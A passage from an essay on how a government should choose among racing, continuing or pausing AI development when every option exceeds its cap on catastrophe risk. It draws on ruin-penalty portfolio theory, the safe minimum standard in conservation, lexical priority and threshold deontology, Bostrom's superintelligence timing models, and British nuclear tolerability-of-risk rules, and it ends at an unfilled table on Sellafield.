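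Arzac illustrates this with two risky assets and a survival level of 0.5 units of wealth. The best portfolio under each cap is:

| Cap on ruin | Share in the first asset | Probability of ruin | Expected wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 35% | No feasible portfolio | | |
| 35% to just under 55% | 50% | 35% | 0.89 |
| 55% to just under 75% | 67% | 55% | 0.97 |
| 75% or more | 100% | 75% | 1.12 |

An investor with a 20% cap is in the government's position, since no portfolio is safe enough. With Arzac's formula, the investor can still choose a portfolio. If c is below about −0.6, the investor splits the money equally between the two assets, and otherwise puts it all in the first.

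No value of c selects the middle portfolio, because a coin toss between the other two has the same 55% chance of ruin and a higher expected wealth (about 1.0, compared with 0.97). A cap can therefore lead an investor to a portfolio that no fixed penalty for ruin would justify, even when the cap is reachable. The same could happen to the government with pause variants A, B and C, which had risks of 6%, 7% and 8% and expected values of 80, 85 and 90. If B's expected value were 84, a 7% cap would select it but no λ would.

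Arzac concludes that no one who accepts expected utility theory should use a fixed cap. He also argues that penalizing ruin leads to sensible behaviour. An investor who starts above the survival level never takes a fair bet that carries some chance of ruin, but always puts at least a little money into a favourable one. This is more reassuring for investors than for the government, because an investor can keep shrinking a stake until the chance of ruin is negligible, while the government has only three policies to choose from.

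His conclusion also depends on the axioms, including continuity, which supporters of the lexical utility model already reject. The theorem therefore gives them no reason to assign catastrophe a finite penalty. Whether decisions should be based on expected value is a separate question.

### Squaring the excess

A government that wants an unreachable cap to keep some influence can square the excess before charging for it:

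> score = expected value − μ × excess²

With a 1% cap, the squared excesses are 196 for race, 81 for the status quo and 25 for the pause. The pause ranks above the status quo when μ exceeds 2.7 ÷ 56, or about 0.048 value points per squared percentage point.

The cap now affects the ranking. At μ = 0.05 the government pauses if its cap is 1% and continues as now if its cap is 2%, although no option meets either. Expanding the square shows why:

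> (p − α)² = p² − 2αp + α²

The α² term is the same for every option, but the middle term varies. Raising the cap reduces the penalty more for riskier options, so it helps the status quo more than the pause.

This penalty violates the independence axiom. With a 1% cap and μ = 0.05, the pause scores 83.35 and the status quo 83.25, so the government prefers the pause. Suppose it can also toss a coin to choose between them. The toss has an 8% catastrophe probability and an expected value of 85.95, and it scores 83.5. The government therefore prefers the toss to the pause, even though the toss only adds a chance of getting the policy it likes less.

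If the coin then lands on the status quo, the government will want to switch to pausing. Someone could exploit this by taking 0.1 value points from it for the toss and another 0.05 for the switch. The government would end up pausing either way, when it could have paused at the start without losing any points. It can avoid this by foreseeing the switch and refusing the toss, or by binding itself to the result. With a linear penalty it needs neither precaution, because a coin toss always scores exactly halfway between the two options.

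Few governments choose policies by coin toss, but uncertain risk estimates cause a similar problem. Suppose analysts think an option's risk is equally likely to be 2% or 10%. The mean is 6%, the same as for the pause, and its squared excess over a 1% cap is 25. Squaring the excess under each estimate and then averaging gives (1 + 81) ÷ 2 = 41. At μ = 0.05, the second method gives the option a score 0.8 points lower than the first does, a much larger difference than the 0.1 points between the pause and the status quo. With a linear penalty, both methods give an excess of 5, provided that every estimate is above the cap.

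Each percentage point of risk adds the same probability of the same catastrophe, so it is hard to defend squaring the excess on the ground that the fifteenth point is worse than the second. A government might lose more public trust the further it exceeds a limit it has announced, but it could count that loss directly when it values each option.

### The safe minimum standard

Conservation economists have softened limits in another way, by keeping a standard firm but allowing an exception when meeting it costs too much. Ciriacy-Wantrup (1951) explained the original standard to Californian farmers in *Dollars and Sense in Conservation*. Some renewable resources have a danger zone, and a resource that falls below it can't be restored, or can be restored only at great cost. The passenger pigeon was lost this way. Nobody knows exactly where the point of no return lies, so he wanted public policy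 to keep a safe distance from it, even if some of the effort later proved unnecessary. He called this limit the safe minimum standard. He expected it to cost little compared with the possible losses, or with national defence, and wanted the country to strive for it "under all conditions".

Richard Bishop introduced the cost exception when he applied the standard to endangered species. In *The Economics of Endangered Species* (1977), he considers justifying the standard with a rule from game theory, which is to choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss, but he finds the rule too conservative. If losing a species could cost at most $300 million, society would have to spend as much as $299,999,999 to save it. In practice, nobody knows the worst case, since a species that looks worthless today may turn out to contain a valuable drug.

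Bishop therefore prefers an analogy with insurance. People insure their houses against fire if the premium is small, but may accept the risk if the premium is too high. Similarly, society should preserve a species "unless its costs are unacceptably large".

Bishop (1978), in *Endangered Species and Uncertainty*, used the California condor as an example. Only about 50 were left, and their last major nesting area looked promising for oil and gas. Bishop estimated that leaving the habitat undeveloped would cost at most about $3 million a year, or roughly 1% of what Americans spent on chewing gum. He considered this small but did not say how much would be too much. He thought society should decide that, and he treated it as a question of how to share burdens between generations.

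#### What supports the exception

Ready and Bishop later showed, in *Endangered species and the safe minimum standard*, that two equally plausible games can represent the choice, one favouring preserving the species and the other favouring letting it die out. They still found the standard intuitively appealing, but concluded that game theory can't justify it.

*Neglected Features of the Safe Minimum Standard* (Seidl and Tisdell, 2000) objects that Bishop changed Ciriacy-Wantrup's original idea. In the original, economists look for the cheapest way to meet the standard and don't weigh the standard itself against its cost. The paper also argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can't determine when a cost is "unacceptably large", because the answer depends on a society's values and institutions.

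A rule with a vague exception can still work as law. Berrens, Brookshire and colleagues (1998), in *Implementing the Safe Minimum Standard Approach*, study endangered fish in the Colorado and Virgin rivers. They find the US Endangered Species Act consistent with the safe minimum standard, which requires protection unless the social costs are "intolerable".

### Stated and unstated prices

Bishop's exception works like a penalty whose size is not stated. Suppose the government has a 6% cap, which only the pause meets, and allows itself an exception for unacceptable losses. Pausing lowers expected value by 2.7 points and risk by 4 percentage points. If the government pauses, it treats avoiding each percentage point of risk as worth at least 0.675 points of value, and if it invokes the exception, at most that much.

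Without a stated penalty rate, λ, ministers can easily contradict themselves. They might refuse to give up 2.7 points to avoid 4 percentage points of risk, then a year later give up 3 points to avoid 1 percentage point in another programme. Reversing both decisions would have reduced risk by four times as much while giving up less, and a published λ would have exposed the mistake.

The exception is even less useful when the cap is unreachable. It lets ministers set aside a standard that requires too great a sacrifice, but no sacrifice would be enough to meet a 1% cap. Bishop came close to this problem with the condor, whose numbers may already have fallen too low for the species to recover. Once ministers set the standard aside, his rule gives them no way to choose among racing, continuing and pausing, whereas a penalty still ranks all three.

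#### Objections to stating a price

A penalty on catastrophe probability requires a probability, and defenders of the safe minimum standard doubt that anyone can supply a meaningful one. Bishop and Scott, in *The Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation and Environmental Economics*, call it "nescience" when people can't list all the possible outcomes, let alone assign probabilities to them. In their example, a dam may make a river too cold for a fish to spawn, but it may also create a new, warmer habitat. With no evidence either way, analysts might give extinction and survival equal chances, so extinction gets 1/2. If they count the two ways of surviving separately, extinction gets 1/3. A linear penalty on the probability of extinction would then fall by a third, even though the evidence hadn't changed.

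A price can also leave out whatever nobody has measured. Bishop and Scott discuss an estimate by Simpson and Craft that one more species is worth about $33,000 to drug research. The estimate omits crops, energy and the natural systems that support life, and it assumes that one drug can usually replace another. On the $33,000 figure alone, the condor would not justify a cost of $3 million a year. A government that based λ only on the economic losses it could measure would similarly underprice catastrophe.

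Another worry is that a penalty makes serious losses routine. The economists Alan Randall and Michael Farmer want a standard that keeps biodiversity out of everyday trades, such as giving up 90 cents' worth of it for a dollar's worth of ground beef. They would let society relax the standard only after an unusually thorough decision process. In the running example, a government with λ = 0.6 would accept another percentage point of catastrophe risk for any gain above 0.6 value points, without a special debate.

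These are good reasons not to let a formula make the choice, but officials who refuse to estimate a probability still have to decide whether the risk a pause avoids is worth what it would sacrifice. Their judgment is harder to check if they don't state the penalty they put on each percentage point of risk. Stating the penalty at least lets people see what they disagree about. In the running example, they only have to settle whether avoiding a percentage point of catastrophe risk is worth more or less than 0.675 value points.

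The two approaches can also work together. Bishop and Scott suggest treating the safe minimum standard as a "soft constraint", which analysts impose to find out what full protection would cost. The government could treat its cap as a trigger for a special decision, much as safety regulators require companies to justify any risk they could reduce further at reasonable cost. No option meets the 1% cap, so analysts couldn't price full compliance, but they could report what each available reduction in risk would cost. Ministers wouldn't have to fix λ beforehand. They would publish the price their choice implied and explain any later decision that priced the same risk very differently.

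## Does an unreachable cap leave only expected value?

Once ministers are judging what each reduction in risk is worth, they may wonder what an unreachable cap still contributes. Someone who thinks it contributes nothing could argue like this:

1. A cap gives the government a reason to prefer one option to another only when it permits one and forbids the other.
2. The 1% cap forbids race, status quo and pause alike.
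3. The only other reasons that bear on the choice are the expected costs and benefits of each option.
4. So the government should choose the option with the highest expected value.

In the running example, that option is the status quo, at 87.3. The cap forbids all three options, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to show either that a cap does more than sort options into permitted and forbidden, or that something besides costs and benefits matters.

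Consent might be such a thing. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. He concedes that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban. This majority requirement could rule out racing however well it scored. But it wouldn't rank the options if a majority rejected each of them, and nobody has asked the world's population to approve the status quo either.

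Supporters of expected value can also include such reasons in the calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains that an outcome's utility only has to represent the strength of the reasons for choosing it, which may differ from how good the outcome is. A government could assign a lower utility to a catastrophe it risked without consent than to one it couldn't have prevented. The argument then doesn't settle what the government should do until someone justifies the utilities.

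### The charge of inconsistency

Suppose the government accepts the argument only because no option is within the cap. By choosing the status quo over the pause, it gains 0.675 points of value for each extra percentage point of risk.

A year later, researchers find a plan with a 1% risk and a value of 80 if no catastrophe occurs, so its expected value is 79.2. The plan meets the cap, and the government's rule now requires it. Continuing as before would add 8.1 points of expected value and 9 percentage points of risk, a gain of 0.9 points per percentage point. The government would be refusing a larger gain per percentage point of risk than the one it accepted a year earlier.

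A critic could conclude that anyone who weighs risk against benefit when every option exceeds the cap has no grounds for refusing to do the same when an option below the cap exists. Whether this is fair depends on why the government had a cap. It might have meant the cap as an absolute prohibition, a threshold for sufficient safety, or a safeguard against its own bad judgement.

### A cap as an absolute prohibition

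The government may believe that nobody has the right to expose humanity to more than a 1% chance of catastrophe, whatever the benefits. An obvious way to represent an absolute prohibition in decision theory is to give the forbidden outcome infinite disvalue, so that no benefit can outweigh it.

Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* shows that giving a death infinite disvalue creates the problem of permissiveness. A doctor has a patient who will die without treatment, and three medicines that would each cure the disease. The first has a 0.2 probability of causing a fatal reaction, the second 0.01 and the third 0.00000001. The doctor clearly ought to give the third. But infinity times any positive probability is still infinity, so if a death has infinite disvalue, all three medicines have an expected utility of minus infinity. A rule that permits any option with the highest expected utility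 therefore permits all three, and even permits leaving the patient to die.

Race, status quo and pause would tie in the same way, as would an option with a 99% risk. An official who uses an infinite penalty to make the prohibition as strong as possible would therefore forbid none of them. Ordinary benefits can't break the tie, because adding a finite number to minus infinity still gives minus infinity, so expected value can't decide between the options under this version of the prohibition either.

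#### Two numbers instead of infinity

Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Moral priorities under risk*, argues that moral theories can keep strict priorities by borrowing neglected tools from decision theory. For this problem, Lee-Stronach and Smith both score outcomes with two numbers, as the lexical utility model does, and the second number only breaks ties. If a death scores (−1, 0) and a mild headache (0, −1), the medicines score (−0.2, 0), (−0.01, 0) and (−0.00000001, 0), and leaving the patient untreated scores (−1, 0), so the third medicine ranks highest.

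In the running example, this approach selects the pause. The prohibition can therefore still rank options even when they all violate it, contrary to the first step of the argument.

The medicine example is a good objection to infinite disvalue, but it is less help in choosing between a strict priority and an ordinary weighing of risks. The three medicines differ only in how likely they are to kill, so any finite disvalue for death also ranks the third one first, and the doctor gives up no benefit by choosing it. The government's options also differ in their benefits, since the pause is worth 7 points less than the status quo if all goes well.

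Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty* distinguishes two kinds of absolutism that lead to different answers here. Under Option Absolutism, whether an act is forbidden depends only on its own possible outcomes and their probabilities, as with the 1% cap. Under Relational Absolutism, it can also depend on the alternatives, so a rule might forbid any act that carries more risk than necessary.

One of Lee-Stronach's tests for such theories is Moral Dominance: if one of two acts is less wrongful and otherwise just as good, only that act is permissible. A fixed cap fails this test when both acts exceed the cap. If two pauses are alike except that one carries a 6% risk and the other 7%, the cap forbids both, while Moral Dominance requires the safer one. Moral Dominance doesn't settle the choice between the pause and the status quo, because they aren't otherwise equally good. To derive the pause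 from Moral Dominance, the government must also assume that safety comes before any ordinary benefit. It then faces the problem of near-ties and Stefánsson's trilemma.

### Huemer's objections to thresholds

Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that it is a mistake to give one consideration absolute priority over others. Suppose some kind of act is absolutely wrong. If any chance of committing it is also forbidden, people can hardly do anything. For instance, almost any action might break a promise the person has forgotten. If only a certainty of committing it is forbidden, the prohibition almost never applies, because almost nothing is certain. A threshold in between avoids both results, but it can permit two acts individually while forbidding them together.

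Two AI projects that each pass a 1% cap can raise this problem, and the obvious remedy is to count their risks together. Huemer argues that this remedy fails on a larger scale. Suppose there is an absolute ban on punishing innocent people, with some threshold of tolerated risk, and a court convicts only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of that threshold. Over millions of trials, the chance that the court punishes at least one innocent person is still far above the threshold, so a rule that counts the trials together forbids almost any system of criminal justice. If each juror instead counts only their own trials, a juror who has already convicted a defendant with a 4% chance of innocence may need stronger proof in the next case than a new juror does.

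Limiting the risk to each individual doesn't work either. In another of Huemer's examples, a soldier in a just war may not impose more than a 10% risk of death on any innocent person. He could end the war by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent. He could also end it by picking one of ten cities at random and destroying it, killing a million innocent inhabitants. The rule forbids the shooting but allows him to destroy the city, because each inhabitant of the ten cities faces only a 10% risk.

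This loophole doesn't apply to human extinction, which would kill everyone, but it does apply to smaller catastrophes. A government that capped each citizen's risk at 1% could accept the certain loss of one city in a hundred if it chose the city by lot.

Huemer instead proposes giving the forbidden act a large but finite weight, W, and counting a probability p of committing it as p × W. In the government's case this amounts to the linear penalty, which made the cap drop out of the ranking. Supporters of expected value will welcome this, but their original argument depended on the cap being unreachable. If Huemer is right, the cap was a mistake from the beginning, and the government should weigh risks against benefits even when some option meets it.

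Lee-Stronach accepts much of this criticism when it is applied to fixed thresholds. He proves that no Option Absolutist theory can at once guide every choice, permit some risks, forbid some acts that aren't certain to violate a constraint, and treat morally equivalent acts alike. He argues that some other versions of absolutism can pass his tests. So the objection is stronger against the government's original cap than against a rule of choosing the safest option, which doesn't need a threshold.

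### A cap as a level of safety that is enough

A cap can also mark a sufficient level of safety, as it did for Encarnación. Smith describes priorities similarly. He thinks a headache matters morally only after people have taken appropriate precautions against loss of life, though he doesn't consider it infinitely less important than a death.

Precautions can be appropriate without removing all risk. Suppose a friend has a headache, and driving to the pharmacy for painkillers has a 0.00000001 chance of killing someone. If protecting life always took priority, the drive would be wrong no matter how many headaches it could cure. Smith therefore introduces a de minimis threshold, a probability below which people may ignore a risk. With a threshold of 0.00000002, the driver may ignore the chance of a death and take the headache into account. Smith leaves open whether people should ignore such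 risks.

A government could treat its 1% cap as a threshold of this kind. All its options lie above the threshold, so it can't ignore any of the risks, and ordinary benefits don't yet count. It therefore pauses, as it would under lexicographic safety first. On this reading, the argument for expected value is backwards, because it would have the government count ordinary benefits when no option is safe enough, and the cap was meant to exclude them until one is.

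People have reason to reduce the probability of catastrophe even if they can't bring it down to the cap. Going from 10% to 6% removes 4 percentage points of the danger the cap was meant to limit, whether or not the remaining 5 points needed to meet the cap can also be removed. One could object that missing a target narrowly is no better than missing it widely. That is true of some targets, but not of this cap. A rope that ends 2 metres above a trapped climber may be no more use than one that ends 5 metres above, whereas each reduction in the probability of catastrophe makes people safer.

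The charge of inconsistency also fails against a government that picks the safest option, because it never traded risk for benefit. It does apply to a government that sets a 1% limit on the risk of catastrophe and then accepts 10% rather than 6% to gain 2.7 points of value.

Ministers might reply that what counts as enough depends on the circumstances. Smith and Lee-Stronach both accept that a de minimis threshold can vary with the moral stakes and with the time and resources available. But high stakes are a reason to lower the threshold, and a minister who raises it to 10% when 6% is available needs a reason other than wanting the status quo. The lack of safer options supports raising it to 6% at most, because there are precautions that would bring the risk down from 10% to 6%.

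### A cap as a safeguard against bad judgement

A government may adopt a cap because it doesn't trust the people who estimate the benefits. People who would gain money or fame from a powerful AI system may sincerely overestimate how much it will benefit everyone else. Haggstrom worries about this with the head of a leading AI developer, who he thinks is driven mainly by glory and ambition and isn't protected from motivated reasoning by intelligence. This is one critic's guess about another person's mind, but a government can want a rule that self-interest can't influence without accusing anyone in particular.

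On this reading, expected value is a poor fallback. The status quo has a higher expected value than racing, 87.3 to 85, but racing would come out ahead if its value without a catastrophe were above 102.7 instead of 100. An official who overestimated that value by 3% would therefore choose the most dangerous option. The cap was meant to stop estimates like this from deciding the matter, and they are no more accurate when every option exceeds 1%.

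The distrust remains even when no option meets the cap, and it can still guide the choice. The government could rely on comparisons that don't involve benefits, such as which option is safest. It could also choose a riskier option only if that option led by a clear margin. If the margin were 5 points of value, the status quo's lead of 2.7 over the pause would be too small, so the government would pause.

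This protection is limited. The same officials usually estimate the risks, and someone keen to race could report the risk of racing as 9%, which would raise its expected value to 91. Bias can also favour stopping, for example if a company expects a pause to hurt its rivals more than itself. Guarding against bad judgement is therefore a weaker reason to pause than believing that safety comes first.

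It does give the government a good answer to the charge of inconsistency. A hospital that forbids surgeons to operate on their own relatives may have to let a patient's sister operate if she is the only surgeon within reach. The hospital can consistently apply the rule again when other surgeons are available, and in the meantime it has more reason than usual to ask for a second opinion.

### Rules that give way in an emergency

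Threshold deontology is a general theory of rules like the hospital's. It holds that some acts are wrong even when they would do somewhat more good than harm, but become permissible when enough is at stake. Someone might refuse to kill one innocent person to save five others, but be willing to do it to save a million. Huemer mentions moderate views of this sort, on which only extreme circumstances outweigh justice or individual rights, and he thinks they avoid the problems of absolutism if they give justice and rights finite weight.

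An unreachable cap need not be an emergency, though it looks like one. In the killing example, people can still obey the rule, with terrible results, whereas the government can't meet its cap whatever it does. A cap can be unreachable even when hardly anything is at stake. With Russell's figure as an annual cap, an option with a risk of 2 in 100 million a year would exceed it. If that were the safest option available, the cap would be unreachable, but nobody would think the government had to abandon its ordinary principles.

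Under threshold deontology, a rule can also give way only in part. Suppose that killing one person would save a million, and that killing a second would save two more. Someone who accepts the first killing can still refuse the second, because two more lives fall far short of the threshold. By the same reasoning, the government cannot avoid the first 6 percentage points of risk, since every option carries at least that much. But it can avoid the 4 points that the status quo adds, and gaining 2.7 points of value is hardly an emergency that would justify them.

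I think the weakest step in the case for expected value is the inference that, because the government must accept some risk above 1%, it may accept any further risk that raises expected value.

If the government strictly refused extra risk, it would again have to choose the badly run pause, which is only 0.1 percentage points safer than the status quo and gives up 42 points of value. It could instead accept avoidable risk only for an extreme benefit, say 10 points of value per percentage point. It would then prefer the original pause to the status quo, because the status quo gains only 0.675 points of value per percentage point of added risk. It would reject the badly run pause, because there the status quo gains about 420. It would also adopt the researchers' 1% plan, where the figure is 0.9, so the inconsistency disappears. However, applying a fixed rate of 10 has the same effect as scoring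 catastrophe at −1,000 and maximising expected value. Used this way, threshold deontology differs from Huemer's proposal mainly in how people arrive at the weight.

### What expected value would recommend

Expected value can select any of the three options, depending on the scores. All the rows below use the same catastrophe probabilities.

| Assumption | Race | Status quo | Pause | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
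| Original scores | 85 | 87.3 | 84.6 | Status quo |
| A race that ends well is worth 105 | 89.3 | 87.3 | 84.6 | Race |
| A catastrophe is worth −100 | 70 | 77.3 | 78.6 | Pause |
| All three are worth 100 if no catastrophe occurs | 85 | 90 | 94 | Pause |

The scores depend largely on whose lives the government counts. Bostrom has worked out two answers, more than twenty years apart, with nearly opposite implications.

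#### Counting only people alive today

The simplest model in Bostrom's 2026 paper compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. It uses the same figures as his timing models, which are 40 remaining years without a launch and 1,400 if medicine then holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when:

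> (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. The limit is this high largely because of the 1,400 years. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

The limit also differs from person to person. It is 99.6% for someone with 5 years left and 94.6% for someone with 75. Bostrom therefore expects the old and the ill to favour an earlier launch than the young and healthy do.

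The calculation treats 1,400 years as 35 times as good as 40. Many people would disagree, but in this model a person would refuse a 15% risk only if they valued the 1,400 years at less than 1.18 times the 40.

Commenters on Bostrom's paper object that people care about more than how long they themselves live. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agrees that such preferences exist, but replies that concern for relatives can also favor moving sooner, since people have parents who can't wait long. He says he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is the correct view, or the one he would endorse overall, but he thinks it may be part of a more plausible view.

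Other commenters point out that a launch could lead to something worse than death, such as permanent servitude. If the bad outcome were as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the limit would drop from 97% to 49%. Better medicine without superintelligence would also lower the limit, to 50% if people could live 700 years without a launch. Bostrom accepts that such progress would justify longer waits, but notes that it has been slow so far.

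Averaging is also a problem. Bostrom remarks that x could be the expected fraction of humanity that a launch kills. Under the model, it would then be better to kill 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, because 0.03 × 1,400 is 42, slightly more than 40. Most people would find that monstrous, and a government that agrees with them can't treat average life expectancy as its only goal.

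The model compares launching only with never launching, but the government's pause is temporary. Someone who accepts the 97% figure can still prefer to wait, and waiting is often optimal in Bostrom's own timing models.

#### Counting future generations

Bostrom (2003) considers everyone who might ever live. He estimates that each second of delay in settling the surrounding galaxies loses the potential for more than 10 trillion lives, even if only biological humans count. He still puts reducing existential risk ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of a few decades loses only a minute share of what is possible, while extinction loses all of it. Since 1% of a billion years is 10 million years, Bostrom concludes that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. In practice, he argues, a utilitarian should simply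 minimise existential risk.

By this calculation, the pause's 4-point advantage over the status quo would justify a delay of more than 40 million years. The 7 points of value that the pause gives up would shrink to almost nothing, as in the last row of the table, unless pausing made the whole future worse, rather than only delaying it.

Bostrom already saw that this depends on counting people who may never exist. Someone concerned only with existing people and those who will exist anyway has to balance safety against speed. In 2026 he set out to analyse the timing of superintelligence from the wider perspective as well, but he says he put that part aside because the paper had grown too long.

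Discounting the future also weakens the argument. Suppose the government discounts later benefits by 3% a year, a rate Bostrom uses in 2026, and counts only what comes after launch. Raising the chance of survival from 90% to 94% would then justify a delay of about 17 months instead of 40 million years.

The argument may also prove too much. If one percentage point is worth 10 million years, a millionth of a point is worth ten years, and no analyst could detect a difference that small. With stakes this large, expected value has the same problem as a lexicographic rule: when two options are nearly tied on risk, a tiny difference in risk can outweigh everything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the weight that expected utility gives to tiny probabilities of astronomical outcomes among its main difficulties. It also describes the problem of cluelessness, which is that even ordinary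 choices have long-term effects nobody can foresee. Officials who can't tell whether a pause makes the next thousand years safer can't decide whether to pause by multiplying a guess by an enormous number.

Finally, Bostrom counts a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, even if nobody dies. A pause that never ended might qualify. If the government counted it as a catastrophe, and a pause had a 5% chance of becoming permanent, the probability of catastrophe under a pause would rise from 6% to 10.7%, making the status quo the safest option.

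### When expected value agrees with minimising risk

If a catastrophe is worth 0, the safer of two options also has the higher expected value when:

> value of safer option ÷ value of riskier option > (1 − risk of riskier option) ÷ (1 − risk of safer option)

Both values assume that no catastrophe occurs. For the pause and the status quo, the right-hand side is 0.90 ÷ 0.94, or about 0.957. The pause therefore has the higher expected value if its value is more than 95.7% of the status quo's, or about 92.9. Its value is 90, which is just short of that. Ministers who disagree about whether safety comes first could still agree on a pause if they found a way to raise its value slightly.

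A lower score for catastrophe or a higher level of risk makes agreement easier. The AI Futures Project's risk figures were 75% at full speed and about 40% with a cap on each company's risk. The right-hand side is then 0.25 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.42, so the capped path has the higher expected value unless it gives up more than 58% of the benefits. People who think AI is this dangerous can choose the safer path without first deciding what an unreachable cap means. The question matters more to people who expect risks like those in the running example, where the options' risks differ by only a few percentage points and the safest option gives up several points of value.

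## Operating above a safety limit: conditions and deadlines

Whichever fallback the government prefers, its option will carry at least a 6% chance of catastrophe, six times what it said it would tolerate. It still has to decide how to behave once it is above that limit. A factory that can't avoid exceeding a pollution limit for a month should keep the excess small and warn the people downstream, but the limit alone doesn't include these requirements.

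### Duties that apply after a first duty fails

Philosophers call duties of this kind contrary-to-duty obligations. Roderick Chisholm showed in a 1963 paper that they are surprisingly hard to state. Suppose a man's neighbours need his help:

1. He ought to go and help them.
2. It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
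4. He doesn't go.

In standard deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation, the first two statements imply that he ought to tell his neighbours he is coming, and the last two imply that he ought not to. Yet all four seem compatible, and philosophers still disagree about how best to resolve the conflict.

Someone who has failed to meet their first duty should decide what to do now based on their actual situation, not on what they would do if they had met it. For example, a government that wanted to meet a 1% cap but is at 6% should not tell AI companies to go ahead or tell the public that the risk is acceptable, even though it could have done both if it had met the cap.

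Unlike Chisholm's man, who could have gone to help his neighbours, the government had no way to meet its cap. If no one is obliged to do what they can't, the government hasn't broken a duty. But the reasons for the cap still apply, so it should reduce the excess risk wherever it can. People may have relied on the cap, so the government should tell them that the risk now exceeds it and by how much. It should also set a date for getting back within the cap and regularly review its options in case a safer one appears.

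These duties leave many questions unanswered, including how much the government should sacrifice to reduce the excess and what happens if the deadline passes. Bishop's exception to the safe minimum standard left similar questions open.

### Britain's limits on tolerable risk

Britain has written rules for activities that exceed a safety limit. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended telling the public how nuclear risks compare with others. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, responded in 1988 with the first version of its tolerability of risk framework.

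HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) sorts risks into three regions. Broadly acceptable risks are small enough that regulators usually leave them alone. Tolerable risks are those people put up with for some benefit, provided the risks are kept as low as reasonably practicable. Unacceptable risks are too high whatever the benefit, so HSE would rule out the activity unless it can be made safer or there are "exceptional reasons" to keep it.

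The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) applies this framework to nuclear sites. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) includes these boundaries for accidents at a site:

| Annual risk | Broadly acceptable below | Unacceptable above |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation from an accident kills a given person off the site | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| An accident kills 100 people or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |

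These upper limits are policy, unlike some limits on radiation doses, which are law. ONR lets an operator exceed a policy limit only if the operator has a clear plan to bring the risk down as soon as is reasonably practicable and shows that it has no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk further in the short term. ONR also considers shutting the facility or restricting what it does. Neither condition requires the operator to tell the public how far above the limit it is.

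Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) considers a ban when no option brings a risk down to a tolerable level. Britain banned 2-naphthylamine, for example, a potent carcinogen that is very hard to contain. But HSE recognises that a ban is an incomplete solution when the hazard is already widespread. Banning asbestos doesn't remove it from old buildings, so someone still has to take it out before demolition. An AI pause would also be an incomplete solution if existing systems, wars and pandemics account for much of the remaining risk.

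#### How much to give up for safety

The duty to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable applies at every level of risk, including above the limit. An operator may refuse a safety measure only if the sacrifice it requires is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would avert. HSE traces this test to Edwards v. National Coal Board, in which the Court of Appeal considered whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a mine road, weighing the risk against the measures needed to remove it.

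Nobody has fixed how far a safety measure's cost must exceed its benefit to count as grossly disproportionate. For high risks, ONR starts from evidence given to the Sizewell B inquiry, which suggested a factor of 10. At that factor, the operator would have to accept a measure unless it cost more than ten times its benefit. ONR expects a very high factor when a risk exceeds a policy limit.

The test gives sensible results in the running example. Compared with the status quo, the pause sacrifices 7 points of value in the 94% of cases where it avoids catastrophe, or about 6.6 points overall. In return, it saves a future worth 97 points in an extra 4% of cases, a benefit of about 3.9 points. The sacrifice is 1.7 times the benefit, far below the threshold of 10, so the government should pause. The badly run pause was only 0.1 percentage points safer than the status quo, and its sacrifice would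 be more than 400 times its benefit, so the government could reject it.

This is another penalty on risk, since a factor of 10 counts the loss from a catastrophe ten times. Like other penalties, it still applies when no option meets the cap, but it also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to take the extra risk. ONR doesn't accept being unable to afford a measure as sufficient reason by itself for omitting it, though operators can schedule improvements when making them all at once would be unsafe.

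#### Limits that industry can meet

HSE says its limits on individual risk "rarely bite", partly because they were set for the activities that are hardest to control. It sets some limits on workers' exposure to hazardous substances in the same way. These are set at a level that is reasonably practicable even for the kind of work that has the most trouble meeting it, so limits of both kinds can almost always be met.

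HSE also took its criterion for accidents that kill many people from an existing hazard. For a single major industrial activity, it treats the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if that risk is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based this limit on the chemical and fuel installations on Canvey Island in the Thames, whose risk ministers judged just tolerable after improvements.

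Setting a cap this way avoids the government's problem, but if officials had raised the 1% cap to 6% because a pause could meet it, the new cap would reflect what was possible rather than what people had good reason to accept. Britain can accept fairly loose limits because operators must keep reducing risk below them. A government that loosened its cap without adding a similar duty would lose most of the protection.

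### Sellafield, where leaving the waste is also dangerous

Sellafield, in north-west England, is the hardest test of ONR's exception. It has waste stores from the 1950s and 1960s that fall well short of modern standards. The government classes the risk from some of them as "intolerable", and one of the worst is the Magnox Swarf Storage Silo.

Shutting the silo wouldn't remove the danger, because the waste would still be inside. If the operator leaves the waste there, the building will continue to decay, which slowly raises the risk and makes the waste harder to remove later. Taking the waste out raises the risk during the work but makes it much lower afterwards. ONR may allow work that temporarily exceeds a policy limit if the later reduction in risk justifies it. It considers how large the excess is, how uncertain the estimates are, and how dangerous the silo would be if left alone. It may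 also prefer simpler protection that engineers can install quickly to better protection that takes years.

The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA), the public body that owns the site's operator, has chosen to empty the silo. Its policy is that when a risk is intolerable, reducing it overrides everything else. The operator has agreed dates with ONR for removing most of the waste. The National Audit Office's *Decommissioning Sellafield* (2024), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog, records what became of them for three of the stores:

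| Store | Date agreed by 2011 | Operator's forecast in 2018 | Date agreed by 2024 |
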